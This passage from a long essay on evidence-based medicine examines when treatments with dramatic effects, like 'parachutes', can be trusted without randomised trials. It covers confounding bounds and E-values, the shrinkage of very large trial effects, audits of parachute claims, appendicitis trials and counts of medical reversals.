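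Their historical list consists mostly of quick effects on conditions that were stable or getting worse. It includes insulin for diabetes, ether for anaesthesia, blood transfusion for severe bleeding, defibrillation for a heart in chaotic rhythm, stitches for large wounds and a three-drug combination for advanced testicular cancer. They drew on a list by Benjamin Djulbegovic, a blood cancer specialist, of non-randomised studies that changed medical practice. The James Lind Library's *Dramatic effects* catalogues original reports of such effects, from an Egyptian papyrus of about 1550 BCE on resetting a dislocated jaw to a 1953 paper on diet in phenylketonuria, an inherited disease. An episodic illness can qualify if there are enough episodes. A 1936 entry describes using ergotamine to end 1,000 migraine attacks.

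Whether an effect is dramatic depends on the disease as much as on the drug. Sulphonamides, the first widely used antibacterial drugs, plainly saved women with childbed fever. They had no such striking effect in some other conditions, and doctors needed controlled trials to tell a moderate benefit from none. Streptomycin was tested in a randomised trial, published in 1948, for tuberculosis of the lungs, from which some patients recover without treatment. In the same year the Medical Research Council reported on streptomycin for tuberculous meningitis, which had killed almost everyone who caught it. Glasziou and colleagues count this as a dramatic effect established without a randomised trial.

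These lists are limited as evidence for the rule because their compilers chose treatments that had held up. Doctors once felt as sure of bloodletting as they did of ether. We can't learn from a list of successes how often an effect that looked dramatic at first turned out to be false. For that, we need either an argument about how large an effect bias can produce or a count of how many very large effects held up later.

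### Why confounding struggles to produce a tenfold effect

The argument about bias comes from the dispute over smoking. In the 1950s, smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might make people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1959, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied that, to explain this difference, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

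The reasoning takes a little algebra. Suppose that an exposure, such as smoking or a treatment, does nothing. Let p₁ be the share of exposed people who have a hidden trait, p₀ the share of unexposed people who have it, and B the number by which the trait multiplies the risk. The useless exposure will then appear to multiply the risk by

(1 + (B − 1)p₁) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)p₀)

This ratio can't exceed either p₁/p₀ or B. To create a false ratio of 10, then, the trait must be at least ten times as common in one group as in the other and must also multiply the risk at least tenfold.

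Those are minimum requirements, and a trait that only just met both would fall well short. Write A for p₁/p₀. The apparent effect is greatest when everyone in the exposed group has the trait, and it then equals

AB ÷ (A + B − 1)

The useless tablet described earlier provides a check. Frail people were four times as common among those who did not take it (80% against 20%), and frailty multiplied the risk of death by five. With these figures, the false ratio can be at most 20/8, or 2.5. The false ratio in the example was 21% divided by 9%, or 2.3, which is within that limit.

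In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this formula into a single number, the E-value. It is the strength that a hidden trait would need in both respects to explain away an observed ratio entirely. Setting A and B both equal to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, where RR is the observed ratio, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

| Observed ratio | E-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
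| 10 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 39.5 |

(For a ratio below one, such as 0.5, take the reciprocal first.)

It is easy to imagine a hidden trait that is 3.4 times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by 3.4. Wealth, general health and the habit of following medical advice might together have that effect. Glasziou and colleagues note that the misleading observational results for hormone replacement therapy and for beta carotene, a vitamin supplement, involved ratios of only about 2 or 0.5. A trait that was 19.5 times as common in one group and multiplied the risk by 19.5 would have to be nearly as powerful as the treatment seems to be, and still go unnoticed. The same paper cites simulations in which confounding produced ratios beyond 5 to 10 only when the associations were implausibly strong. It also cites a comparison of control groups from multicentre trials, in which modest confounding was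 very likely but ratios that extreme were not.

Confounders of this strength do exist. Suppose that 90% of people who carry a cigarette lighter smoke, against 5% of everyone else, and that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20. Carrying a lighter would then appear to multiply the risk by 9.3. Anyone would think of smoking at once, and the rule assumes that a confounder strong enough to produce a spurious tenfold effect should usually be this easy to spot. That assumption is reasonable, but researchers have to know the condition well enough to recognise the confounder.

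The E-value also does not account for errors in the observed ratio, such as those from an investigator who judges the results too hopefully or a journal that publishes only successes.

### How few patients it takes

An all-or-nothing effect can be statistically significant with very few patients. Suppose that four treated patients recover and four untreated ones don't. If the treatment did nothing, the same four people would have recovered anyway, and there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight to treat. One of those ways puts every recovery in the treated group, and one puts every recovery in the untreated group. These two results are equally extreme, so the two-sided P from Fisher's exact test counts both and is 2/70, or about 0.029.

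| Treated patients, all recover | Untreated patients, none recover | Two-sided P | Rate ratio (counting half a recovery among the untreated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 2/924 = 0.002 | 12 |
| 7 | 7 | 2/3,432 = 0.0006 | 14 |

Six patients in each group are enough to pass both parts of the rule. With a longer record of failure, two new patients may be enough. If the last 100 people with a disease all died and the first two to receive a new drug both live, the probability that the only two survivors would be the two treated patients by chance alone is 1 in 5,151.

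These calculations assume that the treated patients were not already more likely to recover than the others. Assigning treatment by lottery makes that true on average, but it may be false if a doctor picks the two strongest patients for a new drug. Comparison with past patients adds another problem, since nursing, diagnosis and other treatments may have improved in the meantime. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* describes a 1982 study by Sacks, which concluded that past patients used for comparison seemed to do worse than the comparison groups in randomised trials, and that statistics could not correct the difference. That bias would make any new treatment look better than it is. Later studies were more encouraging. One review of 99 studies on five clinical topics found that observational studies and trials gave very similar results on average, though it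 looked at observational designs other than comparison with past patients.

Past patients make a safe comparison when their outcome was never in doubt. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that if death within a short time is almost certain, a control group can't improve the evidence. One of the three works for a company that makes defibrillators, which shock a heart out of a chaotic rhythm. Their argument is sound for patients whose hearts are already in that rhythm, but it doesn't settle whether people who are only at higher risk of developing it should wear or carry a defibrillator, because most of them may never need one and their outcomes are much less predictable.

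### What guideline writers and regulators accept

Most guideline writers use a lower threshold than 10. GRADE, an influential system for rating evidence, has four levels of certainty, from very low to high, and has traditionally started observational studies at "low". According to Semrau and colleagues, a twofold effect can raise the rating by one level and a fivefold effect by two, which would bring an observational study to "high", where a good randomised trial starts. MAGICapp's *How to rate up the quality of evidence*, a help page for guideline writers, sets conditions for these increases. A ratio between 2 and 5 (or between 0.5 and 0.2) counts as large only if there are no plausible confounders. A ratio beyond 5 (or below 0.2) counts as very large if the studies have no serious problems with bias or precision. Writers should be more willing to raise the rating when the effect is rapid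 and departs from the previous course of the patient's condition, which is close to Glasziou's idea of signal and noise.

The current guidance, *Core GRADE 4* (2025), keeps the principle but states only that users "can consider" raising the rating when the pooled results of well conducted non-randomised studies suggest a large or very large effect. This caution is sensible, particularly at the lower threshold, a ratio of 2. That ratio has an E-value of 3.4, so the decision depends almost entirely on somebody's judgement of which confounders are plausible. The observational results for hormone replacement therapy were right at that threshold.

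Drug regulators face the same decision with more at stake. Djulbegovic, Glasziou and colleagues (2018), in *Larger effect sizes in nonrandomized studies are associated with higher rates*, examined the 723 new drugs that the European Medicines Agency approved between 1995 and 2015. The agency had approved 51 of them (7%) without randomised data, for 71 uses in all, mostly cancers and rare diseases. For 20 of those uses it said that it would like a randomised trial later. The effects were larger where it made no such request, with a pooled odds ratio of 12.0 against 4.3. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups.)

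Effect size only partly explained the agency's decisions. The rate ratio was 10 or more for just 16 of the 50 uses for which it wanted no further trial, and for 4 of the 20 for which it did want one. The comparisons were often rough. Djulbegovic and colleagues had to search the literature for a comparison group in 45% of cases, and survival was the main outcome in only 6%. In one advanced form of leukaemia, standard chemotherapy did better than imatinib on the main outcome, remission as measured in the blood. The agency approved imatinib anyway because the drug could clear the genetic signs of the disease, which chemotherapy almost never did.

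American approvals follow a similar pattern. Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues found that 68 of 677 applications under two special programmes were approved without randomised trials (*US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices*, 2019). Only nine of the 68 had a ratio of 10 or more. Neither study found a clear effect size above which regulators stopped asking for trials.

A later analysis, *When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, combined 134 European and American approvals and suggested a tenfold difference from past patients as a benchmark. That matches Glasziou's number, but it reflects only what satisfied regulators. Nobody went on to check how many of the approved drugs worked, so the analysis isn't evidence that ten is the right number. Djulbegovic himself, with the statistician Iztok Hozo and two others, concluded in 2022 that nobody can identify a threshold above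 which trials become unnecessary.

### How often very large effects occur, and how often they last

Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) made the most extensive count of very large effects in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*. They took 85,002 forest plots from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large library of surveys of trials. Each forest plot charts the trials of one comparison on one outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012) gives the number of trials as 228,220. Pereira and colleagues called an effect very large if its odds ratio was at least 5 and it was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

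Such effects were fairly common in single trials. The first published trial found one in 9.7% of the plots, and a later trial found one in another 6.1%. Most of these trials were very small, with a median of 18 events (deaths, recoveries or other outcomes being counted) in the first trials and 15 in the later ones. Pereira and colleagues then drew 250 topics at random from each group and examined the results of pooling all the trials on each topic.

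| | Very large effect in the first trial | Very large effect only in a later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that shrank on pooling | 90% | 98% |
| Median odds ratio in the single trial | 11.88 | 10.02 |
| Median odds ratio after pooling | 4.20 | 2.60 |

The pooled effect stayed very large, with P below 0.001, in only 46 of the 500 topics (9.2%), and none of the 46 concerned deaths. StatsChat's *Use this new treatment while it still works* (2012) mentions two of the well-confirmed large benefits, from bed-wetting alarms for children and a drug that relieves symptoms of ulcerative colitis. Pereira and colleagues found one treatment in the whole database with a large, well-supported effect on survival, which was heart-lung support for newborns with severe respiratory failure.

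The shrinkage came mainly from selection rather than confounding, since all these trials were randomised. If a drug raises recovery from 20% to 40% and is tested on 20 patients, with 20 more for comparison, then on average eight treated patients and four untreated ones will recover, an odds ratio of 2.7. But if four untreated patients recover, the result is significant only when at least 11 treated patients do, which gives an odds ratio of at least 4.9. A trial this small can therefore reach significance only when its result overstates the effect, so a collection of significant results from small trials will overstate effects too.

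*Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a guide from 1976, warned that if researchers publish only trials with large differences, the first few published studies of a treatment will almost always overestimate its benefit, even when the benefit is real. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) examined 23,551 trials and found that most were much less able to detect the actual effects than their designers intended, so significant results tended to seriously overestimate those effects. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* reports that odds ratios in small trials were on average 15% more favourable than in large ones, and 19% more favourable in small trials published before the first large one.

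Large effects may also come from weaker research. *Trustworthiness and Transparency Features Were Less Frequent in Randomized Trials* compared 152 recent trials that reported a large effect in their abstract with 175 that did not. Of the trials reporting a large effect, 45% had a protocol registered in advance, compared with 61% of the others. Registration makes it harder for researchers to search for a striking result afterwards.

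Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues, in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker* (2016), asked whether a very large effect in one trial makes further trials unnecessary. They defined "very large" more strictly, as a rate ratio of at least 5 or at most 0.2, and looked for cases with a later large trial to check the result. Physician's Weekly reports that only 44 of the 85,002 plots qualified, and that the original trials were small, with a median of 99 patients. In 43 of the 44, the later result was closer to no effect.

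These counts don't directly test the rule of ten. They use odds ratios, and an odds ratio of 5 can be a much smaller effect than it sounds. If 80% of treated patients recover against 44% of the others, the odds ratio is 5.1 but the rate ratio is only 1.8. The counts also use P below 0.05, where Glasziou asks for 0.01. Effects usually shrink, but the rule was meant to establish whether a treatment works at all, and an effect can shrink a great deal and still be real. A drug whose odds ratio drops from 12 to 4 is still a good drug, even though its benefit was overstated at first.

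The samples also leave out the treatments that matter most to the parachute argument, such as ether, which nobody tests against no ether in a large trial. The Cochrane plots include only treatments that somebody chose to test in a trial, and Nagendran's 44 include only those that somebody thought worth testing again on a large scale. These studies therefore show that very large effects are rare and fragile among treatments that doctors were unsure about, but they don't show how rare such effects are in medicine as a whole.

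Randomised trials can also find large effects. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, in *Estimation of an Upper Limit on the Maximum Effect*, collected 716 cancer trials from 1955 to 2018, with nearly 350,000 patients. The largest effect was an odds ratio of 45, but its margin of error ran from 2 to 1,008, so the result was compatible with anything from a modest benefit to an enormous one.

### What the rule leaves out

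Glasziou and colleagues admit that a threshold of 10 is a matter of judgement, and compare it to the convention that treats P = 0.05 as significant. Because of that convention, researchers have learned to treat 0.049 and 0.051 as different kinds of result, and they could come to treat ratios just below and above 10 the same way. But the E-value rises smoothly through 10, from 17.5 for a ratio of 9 to 21.5 for a ratio of 11.

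The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of threshold. If 15% of patients recover untreated, a perfect cure multiplies the recovery rate by only 6.7 and fails the test, but it would pass easily if we counted the patients who stay ill. The rule also does not favour the most important effects. A treatment that raises survival from 20% to 80% has a ratio of only 4, whether we count survivors or deaths, while a pill that cuts a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000 has a ratio of 20.

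A more serious problem is that the rule applies to one effect at a time. A treatment may pass on its intended benefit and still do harm that only a trial would reveal, because the harm is slower, rarer or hidden among events that were already common. Encainide and flecainide did harm of this kind. Observers can catch dramatic harms without a trial, and the James Lind Library's catalogue includes the 1961 report that linked thalidomide to birth defects. A doctor who relies on the rule will therefore tend to notice large benefits and miss moderate harms, and the danger is greatest with drugs that people take for years.

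The rule also doesn't help doctors choose between two treatments that both work. The mother's kiss freed the bead in 15 of 19 children, so even a method that never failed would do better by a factor of only 1.27, and doctors would need a randomised trial to detect a difference that small reliably. Glasziou and colleagues recommend such trials for techniques of similar merit. They say the same of fundoplication, calling whether it beats drugs or other operations "a different question". That question is usually the one that matters to patients with heartburn, because they can already buy antacids.

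## Are the treatments that doctors compare to parachutes really like them?

A randomised trial can test a doctor's claim that a treatment is like a parachute. Michael Hayes, Vinay Prasad and two colleagues published the first large check of such claims in 2018. Among the 822 papers that had cited Smith and Pell by early 2016, they found only 35 (4.3%) that used the parachute comparison to defend a particular practice. They then searched for randomised trials, finished or unfinished, of each practice. Xu and Prasad repeated the exercise for papers from April 2016 to September 2020 and found 21 more claims.

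| | Hayes and colleagues | Xu and Prasad |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute claims | 35 | 21 |
| Practices with a trial | 22 | 14 |
| Trials supported the practice | 6 | 5 |
| Trials found no benefit, or harm | 5 | 7 |
| Trials gave mixed results | 5 | 2 |
| Trials halted | 2 | 0 |
| Trials still running | 4 | 0 |
| Largest absolute risk reduction | 30.8 points | 44 points |

Hayes and colleagues could calculate an absolute risk reduction for five of their six supported practices. The reductions ranged from 11 to 30.8 percentage points, compared with more than 99 for parachutes.

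Across both studies, 30 practices had results, and trials clearly supported 11 of them. At least one practice, putting stents in kidney arteries, appears in both lists. Hayes and colleagues argued that comparing a treatment to a parachute is no evidence of whether it works. They said trials supported half of the practices if mixed results count as successes, which is about the success rate of trials that doctors start in real uncertainty. But that half is 11 of 22 practices, six of which had no result yet. Of the 16 that did, the share is 69% with the mixed results and 38% without them. The treatments may therefore have done somewhat better or somewhat worse than those in trials started in real uncertainty, but in either case they did far worse than anyone would expect of a parachute.

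### What the claims were about

Kenneth Lin, a family doctor writing on KevinMD, lists stents for narrowed kidney arteries among the practices that trials refuted. Stents, small mesh tubes that hold the artery open, did not reduce heart attacks and other cardiovascular events compared with drugs alone. They seem like an obvious help because a narrowed kidney artery can raise blood pressure. Some specialists reply that doctors kept the patients who most needed a stent out of the trials. Xu and Prasad answer that no trial has shown a benefit in any group of patients. The specialists therefore still have to prove a benefit, although the lack of such a trial doesn't show that the excluded patients would have gained nothing.

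Lin's other example is pushing blood sugar unusually low in people with type 2 diabetes. Trials found that this did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. He had inherited several patients whose previous doctors had added second or third drugs to do this, which raised the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. He stopped the extra drugs.

Nusinersen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, is a more awkward case. A 2017 paper argued that researchers could not ethically randomise patients with the disease, and could not hide from them who was getting treatment. A trial that did both, using a sham procedure, had started years earlier, though its results did not appear until 2018. Motor function improved in 57% of the treated patients and 26% of the others. Xu and Prasad record the claim as "supported", and the drug does work, but the paper was wrong that such a trial was impossible.

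Hayes and colleagues also objected to the parachute comparison because only 18 of the 35 claims they studied concerned death or live birth. The rest concerned outcomes such as infection, pain, weight gain and the repair of dental fillings. This objection is weak because how much an outcome matters is separate from how plainly a treatment affects it. A bead in a child's nostril is a minor problem, yet anyone can see that the mother's kiss has removed it.

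One practice on the 2018 list, surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, suggests how doctors become so sure. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) traces the citations in 51 follow-up studies of the operation. The surgeons cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned whether the operation worked was cited only twice. A surgeon reading this literature would have found dozens of papers in agreement and might easily have mistaken them for independent evidence.

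### Do the trials test the claims?

Some of the trials are a poor match for the claims they were used to check. One paper in Xu and Prasad's list recommended delivering clot-dissolving drugs into an artery after a stroke. They checked it against a trial in which doctors injected the drug alteplase into a vein three to four and a half hours after the stroke. Another paper recommended early transfusions of plasma and platelets for injured patients. One of the two trials they checked it against compared saline with Plasma-Lyte, a salt solution that contains no plasma.

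The worst match between a claim and the trial cited against it concerns scanning. One paper had called X-rays, CT or ultrasound for critically ill patients common sense. Xu and Prasad count this as refuted by a trial in which trauma patients had either an immediate whole-body scan or conventional imaging, with CT where doctors thought it necessary. Both groups were due to have some kind of imaging, so the trial could not show whether imaging helps.

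Even the largest benefit in either study, 44 percentage points, comes from a trial that doesn't match the claim. The claim was about drugs that raise the number of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, in patients who have lost them through chemotherapy. The trial tested one such drug in people with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow diseases. Platelets responded in 47% of treated patients and 3% of the rest. Platelet count is also a surrogate for bleeding.

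In two of the seven "refuted" cases, one about kidney stents and one about hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, the writers complained that the existing trials were unreliable. Xu and Prasad answered them with more trial results. Those results may well be right, but they don't address the complaint.

Prasad, who has firm views on trials, also co-wrote both studies and helped to decide which papers counted as parachute claims and which trials tested them. Powell and Prasad (2022), in *Where are randomized trials necessary*, hold that "almost everything in biomedicine can be randomized". A reader who thought trials were overrated might have matched some claims differently, and Xu and Prasad invite others to try. However, the loose matches don't all favour Prasad's view, since the stroke and platelet trials count as support for the treatments. Several treatments would also count as failures under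 any reasonable matching, including kidney stents and a balloon that doctors inflate inside the womb to stop bleeding after childbirth. The balloon did not reduce deaths in trials across five African countries.

A more serious problem is which treatments enter the count at all. Nobody writes a paper to defend stitching a large wound. Doctors cite the joke when a colleague has asked for a trial, so the sample consists largely of treatments that somebody already doubted. The 13 practices for which Hayes and colleagues found no trial include mechanical ventilation for injured lungs, emergency airway management and surgery for bleeding between the skull and the brain. These are probably the closest things to parachutes on the list, and because nobody has tested them, they contribute nothing to the tally of results. (The same group includes injecting the arthritis drug etanercept near the spine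 to treat the after-effects of a stroke, which is nobody's idea of common sense.)

Hayes and colleagues tried to estimate how rare it is for a treatment to really be like a parachute. They took a list of nearly 50 treatments that doctors accept without trials and divided that number by the 80,000 or so medical practices in the Cochrane database, which gave 0.06%. The calculation doesn't work because the 80,000 are actually the forest plots that Pereira counted, and a single drug may appear in dozens of them. The 50 treatments are also only the examples that somebody thought of.

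Both studies treat the existence of a trial as evidence against a parachute claim, on the grounds that doctors would not have run one if the answer were obvious. A trial does show that some researchers thought the question was open, but they may have been wrong, as Howick suspects they were in the trial of radiotherapy for goitre. Researchers also run trials long after a question has been answered. *Research Waste in Randomised Control Trials of Spinal Manipulative Therapy* (2026) concludes that, since as early as 2002, trials of spinal manipulation for chronic low back pain have added nothing to our understanding of whether it works.

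### How much benefit should a parachute claim require?

No treatment in either study came near the parachute's 99 points, and Powell and Prasad say medicine has yet to discover one that does. But their article mentions insulin, which turned one form of diabetes from a fatal disease into one people live with for decades. Treatments like insulin are missing from the figures because nobody randomised patients to go without them.

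A treatment can also be worth having if it reduces absolute risk by far less than 99 points. With a reduction of 30.8 points, doctors treat three or four people for one to benefit. Aspirin after a heart attack prevents one event for every 100 patients treated, and doctors rightly prescribe it. The reduction also can't be larger than the risk patients started with. If 30% of patients die without treatment, a perfect cure reduces the absolute risk of death by 30 points.

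The rate ratio is more useful for deciding whether a trial was necessary, because it shows whether confounding could have produced the effect. Nusinersen raised the rate of improvement by a factor of 2.2. A device that repairs leaking heart valves, also on Xu and Prasad's list, cut hospital admissions from 67.9% to 35.8%, a factor of 1.9. Both treatments are valuable, but their E-values are only about 3.8 and 3.2, so doctors who compared treated and untreated patients without a trial could not have been sure that the treatment caused the difference. Only the platelet drug exceeds Glasziou's tenfold threshold, with a ratio of nearly 16, but that ratio is for a laboratory measurement.

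### The appendix

Removing an inflamed appendix used to be one of the best medical examples of a treatment like a parachute. In *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, the philosopher of science John Worrall (2007) listed it among treatments that no sensible person doubts, along with penicillin for pneumonia and aspirin for a mild headache. He wrote that no randomised trial had ever tested any of them, and "none presumably ever will". He asked readers to imagine the outcry if patients with acute appendicitis were randomised to "placebo surgery".

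Worrall argued that if doctors had only opinion to go on, reasonable ones would demand a trial of appendix removal. Instead, the idea horrifies them, which he thought made sense only if they already had good evidence from another source. He concluded that trials cannot be the only real evidence. That conclusion is sound, but doctors' horror is not a reliable sign that they have good evidence. Worrall himself describes how doctors trusted bloodletting, in many cases for centuries, and believed that their experience supported it.

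His prediction was already false when he published it. In *Long-Term Outcome of Nonoperative Treatment of Appendicitis*, Pátková, Svenningsson and colleagues (2023) followed up two Swedish trials that had randomised patients to surgery or to treatment without it. One, with 40 patients, began in 1992 and was published in 1995. The other recruited 252 men from 1996 to 1999. About two decades later, 82 of the 137 traceable patients assigned to treatment without surgery (60%) still had their appendix.

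A larger Finnish trial, APPAC, randomised 530 adults between 2009 and 2012 to open surgery or ten days of antibiotics. All had "uncomplicated" appendicitis on a CT scan, with no sign of a burst appendix, an abscess, a tumour or an appendicolith (a hard lump blocking the appendix). After a year, according to *Antibiotics alone versus appendectomy to treat uncomplicated acute appendicitis in adults*, treatment had succeeded in 99.6% of the surgical group and 72.7% of the antibiotic group. This gap of about 27 points exceeded the 24 points the investigators had decided in advance to tolerate, so antibiotics did not meet the trial's standard.

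That comparison held the two treatments to unequal standards. Surgery counted as a success if the operation was completed, but antibiotics counted as one only if they kept appendicitis away for a year. Sensible Medicine's *Antibiotic Management of Nonperforated Appendicitis is Inferior to Appendectomy* objects to similarly unequal endpoints in a later Lancet trial that also found antibiotics inferior.

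APPAC's ten-year follow-up is the longest of any modern trial. In *Antibiotic Therapy for Uncomplicated Acute Appendicitis*, Salminen, Salminen and colleagues (2026) report that 44.3% of the antibiotic group had had their appendix removed by then, and that appendicitis had definitely returned in 37.8%. Complications had affected 27.4% of the surgical group and 8.5% of the antibiotic group. In an editorial reprinted in Medical Brief's *The appendicitis gamble*, the surgeon Anthony Charles warns against relying on that difference, because most surgeons now operate through small incisions and cause far fewer complications. He also worries about cancers that go unnoticed in an appendix left in place.

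Patients were divided too. Sensible Medicine's *When does shared decision-making mean recommending ineffective therapies* reports that 78% of patients who had surgery and 67.3% of those who took antibiotics would choose the same treatment again. Among those who took antibiotics but still needed surgery, only 46.6% would.

Worrall could reply that he meant a comparison with no treatment, and that antibiotics are a treatment. Finnish researchers have since come close to that comparison. In *Antibiotics versus placebo in adults with CT-confirmed uncomplicated acute appendicitis (APPAC III)*, Salminen, Sippola and colleagues (2022) randomised patients to antibiotics or a placebo, with surgery only if they failed to improve. Nobody died, and within ten days 27 of the 31 patients on placebo (87%) and 34 of the 35 on antibiotics (97%) had recovered and gone home without surgery.

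The trial had 66 patients and was designed to detect a gap of 25 points, so it could easily have missed a real gap of ten. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of antibiotic therapy versus no antibiotics on nonoperative management outcomes*, found three trials of this question, with 437 patients in total. One assigned treatment by alternate months, which has the same weakness as Fibiger's alternate days. The two properly randomised trials gave a rate ratio for early success of 1.03, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.15. Lin and colleagues call the evidence insufficient. But *Swedish national guidelines for diagnosis and management of acute appendicitis* (2025) concludes from two placebo trials that doctors should not use antibiotics for uncomplicated appendicitis, and rates the evidence as strong. Lin and colleagues' reading is safer, because finding no difference in trials this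 small is weak evidence that none exists.

If antibiotics add little, many of the patients whose treatment with them was counted as a success in the earlier trials would have recovered anyway. Doctors had long suspected this. *Three Centuries of Appendicectomy* (Herrod, Kwok and Lobo, 2022) quotes D'Arcy Power, who wrote in 1889 that simple cases should recover with medical treatment and that surgeons should treat those that got worse.

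The trials therefore refute part of what Worrall said. Researchers did run them, and immediate surgery is not the only reasonable treatment for acute appendicitis. Patients in the control groups also fared much better than he expected. But they could all have an operation if they got worse, so the trials compare immediate surgery with surgery only if needed. No trial has withheld surgery from people with a burst appendix and spreading infection, and nobody proposes one. Elsorougi and Ahmad (2026), in *Antibiotics versus appendectomy for uncomplicated acute appendicitis*, still favour surgery when perforation is suspected or there is an appendicolith. In pooled data from six trials, 15% of patients with an appendicolith had complications on antibiotics, compared with 6.3% after surgery.

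Surgeons knew that a burst appendix could kill, and they believed that any inflamed appendix would burst if left alone. That belief turned out to be false for most patients with uncomplicated disease. Without CT scans, surgeons had little chance of telling these patients from those with severe disease, so it was reasonable to operate on everyone. But they were wrong to assume that what they knew about severe cases also applied to mild ones.

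### Claims since 2020

Nobody appears to have extended the count of parachute claims past September 2020, but doctors still argue that particular practices need no trial, or no further trial. *Benefits of targeted deployment of physician-led interprofessional pre-hospital teams* (2025) defends sending doctors out with emergency crews, and says that another randomised trial is highly unlikely for logistical, ethical and financial reasons. It relies instead on studies of what happened when Wales and Scotland added such teams to their air ambulances. Cost and logistics may justify relying on weaker evidence, but they don't show that the benefit is obvious. Other specialists resist the comparison in their own field. A columnist in AuntMinnieEurope's *Parachutes, belief, and intellectual curiosity* lists procedures performed through blood vessels, including some repairs of complex aneurysms, whose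 advantage over the alternatives is not self-evident.

The strongest recent candidate for a parachute-like treatment is dostarlimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack cancer. Doctors gave it to patients with a type of rectal cancer whose cells cannot repair certain errors in their DNA. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* reports that standard examinations found no remaining tumour in any of the first 12 patients, and that none had needed the usual surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, but advanced rectal tumours do not vanish by themselves, so no one needs a randomised trial to know that the drug shrinks them. Patients also need to know whether they will live as long as they would with the usual treatment, which already cures many people. The results from the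 first 12 patients don't show this, because it depends on how many cancers come back over the following years.

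## How often do accepted practices fail when they are finally tested?

Doctors who use dostarlimab, a new drug, know which results are still missing, but they may not notice that a practice routine for decades was never properly tested. When such a practice is tested later, better evidence sometimes shows that it is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. This is called a medical reversal. Vinay Prasad, who co-wrote both studies of parachute claims, also worked on the two main counts of reversals.

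### Two counts of reversals

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, Mayo Clinic Proceedings, 2013) reviewed every original article published in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) over ten years. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice. Nearly three-quarters of those examined a new practice, and the other 363 tested one already in use. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered more journals but only randomised trials.

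| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | NEJM, 2001–2010 | JAMA and the Lancet, 2003–2017; NEJM, 2011–2017 |
| Studies of a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 |
| Studies of an established practice | 363 | 1,644 |
| Reversals | 146 (40%) | 396 (24%) |
| Practice reaffirmed, or result unclear | 217 (60%) | 1,248 (76%) |

In the first count, 138 of the 217 other studies reaffirmed the practice they tested, so reversals and reaffirmations were about equally common. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked each apparent reversal against systematic reviews and dropped 19 that a review contradicted. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive about 109, and nobody had reviewed the other 78.

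Both teams made many judgements, and some of them inflate the second total. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if they could show that anyone used it outside a trial, even occasionally. They also counted trials rather than practices, so a practice can appear more than once. Their 20 published examples include two trials of bypass surgery on a beating heart.

Some of the "reversals" rest on trials that were too small to settle the matter. In one, 9.4% of pregnant smokers given nicotine patches stopped smoking, against 7.6% of those given a placebo. The margin of error on the odds ratio ran from 0.82 to 1.96, so the patches might have been useless or might have nearly doubled the odds of stopping. Another "reversal" rests on a trial of breast screening for women in their forties, which found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer with screening, a difference that chance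 could explain. That reversal has since been partly undone. The trial's final results, published in 2020, showed a statistically significant reduction of 25% over the first ten years, and since 2024 an official American panel has advised women to start screening at 40.

### Why 40% is not the failure rate of medicine

Advisory Board (2013), an American healthcare research firm, summarised the first count by writing that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. The count doesn't support that estimate, because researchers don't pick practices at random for testing. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are ineffective. Researchers test only the practices they doubt, which are half of the ineffective ones and one in 12 of the effective ones. Then 50 of their 125 trials (40%) will be reversals, although only 10% of all the practices are ineffective.

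Some evidence suggests that researchers do choose in this way. Haslam, Powell and Prasad (2022), in *How Often do Medical Specialties Question the Practices that They Perform?*, examined recent issues of leading journals in 14 specialties and found 144 studies of an existing practice. In 98 of these (68%), the study's researchers expressed doubt about the practice. Journals add a second layer of selection, since an editor may prefer a trial that overturns a practice to one that confirms it. The share of trials that overturn a practice also varies with the journals examined. In leading cancer journals, 64 of 495 trials of established practices (13%) were reversals, according to *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*.

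The true failure rate could also be higher than it looks, because many doubtful practices never reach a trial. A company has little reason to pay for a test of something that already sells. Industry was the sole funder of 9% of the reversal trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, though it funds between 35% and 49% of registered trials. Nobody knows what share of accepted practices would fail if researchers tested a random sample. Still, general acceptance is weak evidence that a practice works, since hundreds of trials failed to find the benefit that doctors had expected.

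### Hormone replacement therapy

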